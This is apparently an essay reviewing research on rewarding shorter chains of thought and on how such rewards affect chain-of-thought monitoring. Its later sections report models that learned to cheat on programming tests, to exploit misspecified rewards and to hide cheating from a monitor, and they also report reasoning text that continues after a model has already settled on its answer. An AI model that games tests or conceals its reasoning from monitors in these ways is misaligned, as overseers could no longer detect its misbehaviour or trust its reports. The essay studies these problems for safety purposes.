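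The strength of the penalty matters as much as its form. *Think Right* (2025) reports that simply favouring shorter responses drastically reduced both length and accuracy, so its method softens the reward for brevity. A strength that suits one model can also be too much for another, as the next experiment showed.

### Dividing the credit between steps

A length penalty gives every token in a response the same credit. When the 3,000-token response in the example receives −0.08, training discourages the steps that led to the answer as well as any padding. *ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts from Arora and Zanette's reward but divides the credit unevenly between steps.

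Nie and colleagues use the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text as it writes. Attention is spread over many components called heads, each of which gives a weight to every earlier token. The models they trained write a long chain of thought, then a short final solution. They looked for heads that, during the final solution, concentrate their weight on the steps the solution needs.

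To find them, Nie and colleagues needed labelled steps. They took 300 questions that the smaller of their two models answered correctly at least 87.5 per cent of the time, and chose a correct response of median length for each. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than human annotators, then labelled every step as necessary, redundant or uncertain. Agreement among the three (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.59 on the smaller model's chains and 0.64 on the larger model's, and the researchers kept only the steps on which all three agreed.

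They chose easy questions because exploration that looks redundant on hard ones can still contribute to the solution. Easy questions and unanimous labels make the data cleaner, but they leave out the cases that are hardest to judge. The instructions also told the labelling models that the final answer was correct, and that checking reasoning that was already right is usually redundant. As in the earlier example about pens, a model with this hindsight would label a worthwhile check as redundant whenever the check found no error.

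Each head gives a step $s_k$ the score

$$S_k = \frac{1}{|s_k|}\sum_{m\in F}\;\sum_{n\in s_k} a_{m\to n},$$

where $F$ is the final solution, $a_{m\to n}$ is the weight that the head gives to token $n$ when the model writes token $m$, and $|s_k|$ is the number of tokens in the step. The score is therefore the attention that an average token in the step receives. The best heads gave the necessary step a higher score than the redundant one in 95 per cent of pairs for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter one. Most heads did no better than chance.

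The labels are not used after this. During training, a step counts as redundant if its average score from the three best heads falls below a threshold. The threshold is the attention that an average token in the response receives, multiplied by the square of the share of responses to that problem that were correct. If half the responses are correct, the threshold is a quarter of that average attention, so fewer steps count as redundant on hard problems. All steps in a wrong response still receive the same credit, but credit varies by step in correct responses.

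| Credit of the whole response | Steps above the threshold | Steps below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Full credit | Reduced credit |
| Negative | No penalty | Full penalty |

In the example, the steps of the 3,000-token response that the final solution draws on would receive 0 instead of −0.08, and its other steps would still receive −0.08. A low-attention check in the 1,000-token response would still receive positive credit, but less.

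Nie and colleagues say that they reduce credit more gently, and later in training, on hard problems, but their printed formula reduces it more sharply and earlier. They also print the length penalty with $\sigma$ applied twice, which would shrink its range to less than a quarter of the original. If their code does the same, the plain penalty in their comparison was weaker than Arora and Zanette's.

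The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. Nie and colleagues trained the plain-penalty versions themselves under the same conditions.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 54.5% | 8,005 |
| 1.5B | Plain length penalty | 62.2% | 4,046 |
| 1.5B | Reduced credit for low-attention steps only | 60.5% | 3,167 |
| 1.5B | ATTNPO | 61.8% | 3,114 |
| 7B | None | 70.2% | 6,561 |
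| 7B | Plain length penalty | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| 7B | ATTNPO | 73.1% | 2,922 |

Most of the improvement over the original models came from reinforcement learning with the plain penalty. For the 1.5B model, dividing the credit between steps then reduced token use by another 23 per cent and accuracy by 0.4 points. Reducing the credit of low-attention steps produced nearly all of that saving but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and protecting high-attention steps recovered 1.3 of those points. Outside mathematics, the 1.5B model trained with divided credit was 1.8 points more accurate than with the plain penalty on programming problems, but 2.8 points less accurate on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

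A stronger plain penalty would also have saved tokens. Nie and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.2 for the 1.5B model and 0.1 for the 7B model, because 0.2 severely damaged the larger model. They don't report results for a model trained with a plain penalty tuned to give the same output length, about 3,100 tokens, so we can't tell from the comparison how much accuracy ATTNPO preserves at a given length.

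Some direct evidence supports the claim that the attention scores identify useful text. Nie and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of steps from correct chains on hard competition problems and had the model write a final solution from the rest. The chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right hardly changed, but it fell when they removed the highest-scoring 30 per cent instead. The test is lenient, because a problem counts as solved even if 31 of the 32 attempts fail. It also shows only which steps help a model write up a solution it has already found.

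### When the scorer is wrong

Any method that treats some steps differently from others will sometimes flag a step that the model needed. In a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 per cent of steps are unnecessary, and that a scorer flags 70 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 140 of the 200 unnecessary ones and 80 of the 800 needed ones. So 80 of the 220 flagged steps, or 36 per cent, were needed.

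This imaginary scorer is much better than ReasonEval. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, its AUC would be about 90, while ReasonEval's is at most 72 on redundant steps. Even so, penalising every flagged step would help overall only if the harm from losing a needed step were less than 1.75 times the benefit of removing an unnecessary one (140 divided by 80).

The errors also become more common as training succeeds. With the same scorer, the share of flagged steps that were needed depends on how many unnecessary steps are left:

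| Unnecessary steps in the chains | Flagged steps that were needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 18% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 5% | 73% |

A scorer that works well on a wordy model could therefore do harm once the model has become concise. The scorer's error rates would probably also change, because the trained model writes differently from the one whose chains the annotators labelled. Developers could collect new labels during training, or reduce the penalty as the chains get shorter.

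The harm from wrongly flagging a needed step as unnecessary depends on how training uses the flag. Under ATTNPO, if the response has positive credit, the step is still encouraged, but less than it would be without the flag. The reward for correct answers also counteracts some mistakes, because responses that omit a step the model needs will fail more often and lose credit. It does not protect steps that only a reader needs, because the answer stays correct without them.

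### What shortening removes

Training for shorter reasoning seems to remove mostly checking and repetition. *ShorterBetter* (Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its training method made responses 50 to 80 per cent shorter without losing accuracy, and reduced repetition, excessive self-verification and exploration of too many alternatives. Nie and colleagues found that phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check" became much rarer during training, even relative to the length of the text.

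Whether that is a loss depends on what the checks did. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied reflection, which they define as the text a model writes after first reaching a possible answer. They used a language model to find each candidate answer in 3,427 responses from each of eight models, and people who checked 426 of its findings judged 94 per cent correct. More than 90 per cent of the reflections only confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. Depending on the model, reflections took up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

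These figures fit the idea that checks seldom find anything but are occasionally valuable. Kang and colleagues also tried always stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, which used 29.9 per cent fewer tokens and lowered accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent. They then trained a small model to predict from the question alone whether reflection was likely to help, and let Qwen3-8B continue to a third candidate answer on those questions. This saved 24.5 per cent of tokens, with accuracy at 81.8 per cent. The question alone can therefore help predict whether a check is worth making, though using the prediction recovered only 0.9 of the 3.8 points of accuracy lost by always stopping early.

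The same reflections were more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues took correct chains in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and cut them after each of the first six candidate answers. They trained two models to imitate each version, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Training on chains cut at the sixth answer led to accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on chains cut at the first, even though the longer chains covered only about half as many questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and better reflection afterwards for 0.3 points.

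Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra text exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem. They also varied the share of training chains in which a reflection corrected a mistake, from none to all. This made no consistent difference to accuracy or to how often the trained models corrected themselves. An annotator could therefore correctly mark a second method as unnecessary for that answer, even though a model would benefit from training on it.

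That result concerns imitation, and a reward for short chains might not have the same effect. Kang and colleagues found that the gains in two models trained with reinforcement learning also came almost entirely from better first answers. This may partly explain why Nie and colleagues' models could become more accurate than the originals while checking less.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* offers evidence that length itself does not help models reason. If it did, shortening a response would reduce accuracy whatever was removed. When two responses followed the same plan and one was at least one and a half times as long, the longer one was 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH-500 across 13 versions of independently trained reasoning models, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. In a separate test, accuracy stayed close to the same when a concise chain was padded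 with fluent text that contained no reasoning, while detailed reasoning of similar length did better.

Models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family were an exception in that study. Among them, the longer response was 1.9 points more accurate, or 3.2 points when a different model judged whether the plans matched. In their research on length penalties, Nie and colleagues and Yi and colleagues trained models from this family, so their results may not show what shortening would do to other models, for which extra words seem to matter less.

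Checking, rather than restatement or elaboration, distinguished the more successful responses for some models in that study. Language models labelled the extra text, but a simple analysis of word frequencies supported the same conclusion. A token count treats a check and a restatement of equal length alike, so this evidence suggests that a penalty that could tell them apart would be better. The penalty would also have to distinguish a first check from repeated ones, since Kang and colleagues' results show that most checking changes nothing.

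### What human labels could add

People could judge things that token counts and attention scores don't measure. If they label each step before reading the next, they could judge whether a check was sensible given the information the model had at that point. They could also identify which steps a particular reader needs. Attention during the final solution is a poor guide to this because it reflects what the model uses to write its summary, not what a student would need to follow that summary.

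But the evidence that people are good at identifying the steps a model needs is weak, and redundancy may not be the most useful quality to judge. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate pairs of reasoning chains for five qualities, including how much of the text was useful reasoning and how much was redundant calculation, digression or commentary. They then trained a model on the pairs that differed most in one quality at a time. Selecting pairs by whether each step followed from the one before was the most consistently effective. They were trying to raise accuracy, however, so redundancy ratings might still help to reduce length.

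ATTNPO suggests an affordable way to test human labels, because it needs labels for only 300 chains. At 40 steps a chain, that would be 12,000 steps, compared with the 800,000 labels in PRM800K. Researchers could therefore pay several people to label every step, and keep the disputed labels.

A fair experiment would train four versions of the same model on the same problems:

| Version | What decides how a step's credit changes |
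|---|---|
| Length penalty only | Nothing, since every step in a response gets the same credit |
| Human labels | A scorer based on people's judgements |
| Shuffled labels | The same kind of scorer, after moving the human labels to random steps in the same chain |
| Model labels | The same kind of scorer, based on language models' judgements |

The researchers would adjust the length penalty until all four versions wrote chains of about the same average length, and then compare accuracy on new problems, including ones much harder than the labelled examples. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a stronger penalty for that of a better choice of steps. The shuffled version would show whether any benefit came from the labels or just from treating steps unequally. To test the separate effect on people who monitor the model, the researchers would also ask readers who had not done the labelling,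 and who did not know which version wrote each chain, to follow the solutions and find inserted mistakes.

The difference might be small. With accuracy near 60 per cent, reliably detecting a gap of one percentage point would take about 38,000 independent answers from each version. Each version would also need several training runs, because two runs with the same reward can differ by chance. Human labels would have added something if the version trained with them were more accurate than both the length-penalty and shuffled versions, or equally accurate and easier for readers to follow. If the version with model labels did just as well on both measures, developers would have little reason to pay people for labels.

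## Whether a reward should judge the reasoning text at all

Even if human labels did well in that experiment, there would still be an objection to using them as a reward. Overseers use chains of thought to see what a model is up to, and a reward that judges the text could make it less useful for that. The argument has three premises:

1. Overseers read the chain of thought to learn what a model is doing.
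2. A reward that judges the text teaches the model to write what the judge likes.
3. Text written to please a judge is weaker evidence of what the model is doing.

A chain of thought is monitorable if a person or an automatic monitor can use it to detect misbehaviour. The text must contain some sign of the misbehaviour, but the monitor doesn't need to know which steps produced the answer, something readers are bad at judging.

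### Do overseers rely on the text?

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists chain-of-thought monitoring as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training and behavioural testing. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's analysis of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI concluded that chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

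There is also a theoretical reason to expect the text to be informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly all leading models can do only a limited number of sequential reasoning steps without writing something down, so on hard enough tasks they have to use the chain as working memory. On easier tasks they may still tend to write out their reasoning, even though they don't need to.

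The main objection to this premise is that the text can be uninformative even when no reward has judged it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with rewards that depended only on the output but favoured the wrong behaviour. On programming problems, for example, they rewarded solutions that passed some of the tests and failed others. On average, the models did what the faulty reward favoured 87 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for models trained on a correct reward. A monitor reading the chains of thought flagged only 18 per cent of these cases.

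These tasks probably needed little reasoning to exploit, so they don't contradict the claim about hard tasks. But they do show that excluding the reasoning text from the reward is not enough to keep the text informative.

### Does the model learn to please the judge?

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, cite earlier work in which training against a monitor made bad behaviour harder to see without removing it. They produced a similar case by training a 7-billion-parameter model to pass visible programming tests without triggering a monitor. In the version they studied, 86.3 per cent of solutions cheated, and the monitor caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating. They chose this version because it concealed its failures, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

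A weaker reward may have no measurable effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested this by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that some of the models OpenAI used to grade outputs in reinforcement learning could also see the chains of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts. OpenAI found no clear effect of this access on the grader's scores, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

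Anthropic exposed about 8 per cent of reasoning to the reward while training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This was not its first such error, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat such exposure as a mistake, which implies that they intend to keep graders from seeing the reasoning. OpenAI has built a system that detects such exposure automatically.

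Redwood Research found OpenAI's evidence mostly reassuring, but pointed out that an average score could fail to reflect the loss of a rare kind of remark. If a model mentions a worrying goal in one attempt in a thousand, and the grader marks down only those attempts, training could remove the remark without changing the average.

This possibility matters more for redundancy labels than for an ordinary grader, because a remark that interests an overseer is often irrelevant to the solution. Suppose a model repairing a program writes, "The tests only use small numbers," and then writes a repair that works for all numbers. An annotator judging progress could reasonably call the remark unnecessary, but an overseer would want to know that the model had noticed the gap in the tests. A redundancy reward would consistently penalise such remarks, even if no annotator meant to hide anything.

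### Does the text become weaker evidence?

The third premise doesn't follow from the second. If a judge prefers careful reasoning and the model starts to reason more carefully, the text and the behaviour improve together. Korbak and colleagues accept that judging the reasoning might make models safer, and that a developer might reasonably trade a little monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour.

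Anwar and colleagues go further and use a reward on the reasoning to make it easier to monitor. The model writes $n$ chains for one question, each followed by an output. Write $p_{ik}$ for the probability that the model assigns to output $i$ when it follows chain $k$, and $T_i$ for the number of tokens in output $i$. The reward for chain $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+p_{i2}+\dots+p_{in})/n}.$$

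The numerator of the large fraction is the probability of the output after its own chain, and the denominator is its average probability after all the chains for the same question. Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the logarithm is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four chains, the reward is zero. The reward is therefore higher when a reader can learn something about the output from the chain that they couldn't learn from the question.

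The method also limits how much the output that follows a given chain can change, to discourage the model from giving its words private meanings. After this training, the cheating model cheated in 26.6 per cent of its solutions instead of 86.3 per cent, and the monitor caught 37.4 per cent of the remaining cheating.

The second premise is weaker here because the reward involves no judge whose taste the model could learn. A redundancy label reflects a judge's taste, so this result doesn't support its use. The two rewards can also conflict. When Anwar and colleagues applied their reward to GPT-OSS-120B, the model's reasoning chains on the science questions in GPQA Diamond grew from 70.8 to as many as 114.5 sentences.

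### Three kinds of pressure

The objection applies differently depending on what the reward measures, but the first premise is the same in every case because it concerns what overseers do.

| Basis of the reward | Does the model learn to please a reader? | Does the text become weaker evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| What the steps say, such as whether they sound honest | Yes | Yes, unless the behaviour improves too |
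| Which steps look necessary | Yes | Partly, because asides and doubts are likely to disappear |
| The number of tokens | No | Possibly, because the model may omit informative steps |

A judge deciding which steps are necessary still has to read them, so a model can get a better score by making an unnecessary step look useful. For example, it might begin a repeated calculation with "Using this result".

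A length penalty doesn't favor one wording over another of the same length. But Korbak and colleagues count training for shorter chains as a way of directly shaping the reasoning, and they warn that it may lead the model to skip important reasoning. They say the reasoning can also be shaped less directly if raters see the chain while rating only the answer, because their opinion of the chain may affect the ratings that a reward model learns from.

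### Is longer reasoning easier to monitor?

The available evidence suggests that shortening chains makes them somewhat harder to monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty, which cut its average chain on GPQA Diamond from 70.8 to 24.1 sentences. A language model then rated the chains from 0 to 4 on two qualities defined in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025): *legibility*, whether a person could follow the text, and *coverage*, whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The geometric mean of the two scores fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA Diamond and from 3.87 to 3.63 on the AIME competition problems.

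Removing two thirds of the sentences lowered the score by about 8 per cent. A chain rated 4 for one quality and 3 for the other would score 3.46, so the average shortened chain was still fairly complete and readable.

The penalty doesn't seem to have removed mainly text that had no effect on the answer. If it had, the share of passages that affected the answer should have risen. By a version of Du and colleagues' test, that share was 29.0 per cent before shortening and 26.4 per cent afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. This is only a rough check, because the passages may have differed in length before and after shortening.

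Anwar and colleagues then trained the shortened model with their own reward. On GPQA Diamond, the model regained 56.3 per cent of the lost score and kept 80.2 per cent of the token savings. On AIME, it regained only 23.6 per cent of the lost score and kept 72.5 per cent of the savings. A milder length penalty might have done as well on AIME, because the share of the savings the model gave up was larger than the share of the lost score it regained.

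*OwlSight* tests the effect of losing redundant text more directly, because Yan and colleagues edited existing chains instead of training a model to write shorter ones. They removed redundant reasoning but kept the answer and the main logical links. They scored a monitor's detection of 11 kinds of behaviour by multiplying the share of positive cases it caught by the share of negative cases it correctly passed. Removing the redundant text lowered the score from 69.6 to 65.5 when the monitor had specific instructions about what to look for, and from 66.8 to 60.8 when it had general instructions.

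The first fall is roughly equivalent to a drop in accuracy from 83 to 81 per cent on both kinds of case. The monitor had learned from unedited chains, so the unfamiliar style of the edited ones may explain some of the fall. Even so, text that was unnecessary for the answer probably contained information the monitor used.

### Would shorter chains mislead people less?

One argument for redundancy rewards is that human overseers, unlike these monitors, might notice more in a shorter text. Emmons and colleagues' measure gives this argument little support. It doesn't penalise verbosity, and all five models they tested scored above 97 per cent for legibility, though a few chains lost marks for being repetitive and circular.

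However, a language model gave those marks. It rated DeepSeek-R1's chains 99.2 per cent legible, whereas the people in Bhambri and colleagues' study found R1's raw chains hard to read. The questions and scales differed, but model ratings may overstate how easily people can read a long chain. None of these studies had people look for misbehaviour in long and short versions of the same reasoning.

Another reply is that idle steps already mislead overseers, so removing them could make the text a more faithful record of the model's reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the internal activations of nine models to estimate when each had settled on the correct answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two matched on only 61.9 per cent of steps. In 58.0 per cent of the detected mismatches, the estimate had already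 stopped changing while the text continued as though the answer were still undecided. Replacing the text of such steps made almost no difference to accuracy.

An overseer who mistakes steps written after the model has settled on its answer for deliberation will be wrong about when the model decided. Li and colleagues found these steps by looking inside the model, and a judge who sees only the text can't reliably identify them. A reward based on that judge's labels would remove steps that look unnecessary and could leave equally unnecessary ones that look convincing. Steps written after the decision may also contain useful information for an overseer, such as what the model believes about the task.

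### Selecting data instead of giving a reward

Developers could instead use human judgements to choose training examples, as Xia and colleagues did with ReasonEval's scores. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because if a model imitates only those of its own chains that a judge accepted, the first training update points in the same direction as it would if accepted chains earned a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0.

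Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's chains contain a certain kind of aside. The judge accepts 40 per cent of chains with the aside and 80 per cent of those without it. Among the accepted chains, the share with the aside is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.80} \approx 5.3\%.$$

If the trained model reproduces that share and the developer repeats the process, the aside will appear in about 2.7 per cent of chains after the second round and 1.4 per cent after the third. It will almost disappear even though the judge never gave a reward.

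One round of selection is less likely than reinforcement learning to teach the model a new way of getting high scores from the judge. A single round can choose only among chains that already exist, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones and reinforces those the judge scores highly. This advantage shrinks with each further round of selection.

Taking the chains from another model avoids repeated pressure on the model being trained, but it can pass on the other model's habits. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier models, and thinks this could plausibly affect monitorability more than the accidental grading did.

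Using the judgements only for evaluation doesn't influence how the model writes its reasoning, as long as the results don't affect training. But if developers repeatedly keep whichever version of a model has the best redundancy score, they are again selecting for text that the judge rates highly, although much more slowly than a reward would.

It would be safer to have people label a sample of chains and estimate how much text is unnecessary for each type of problem. The developer could then set a stronger length penalty for types with more waste. A chain's wording would not affect its reward, so the model would not be rewarded for making a step look necessary. The penalty could still remove text that an overseer needs, and this method would lose the main advantage of labelling steps, which is knowing which ones to remove.
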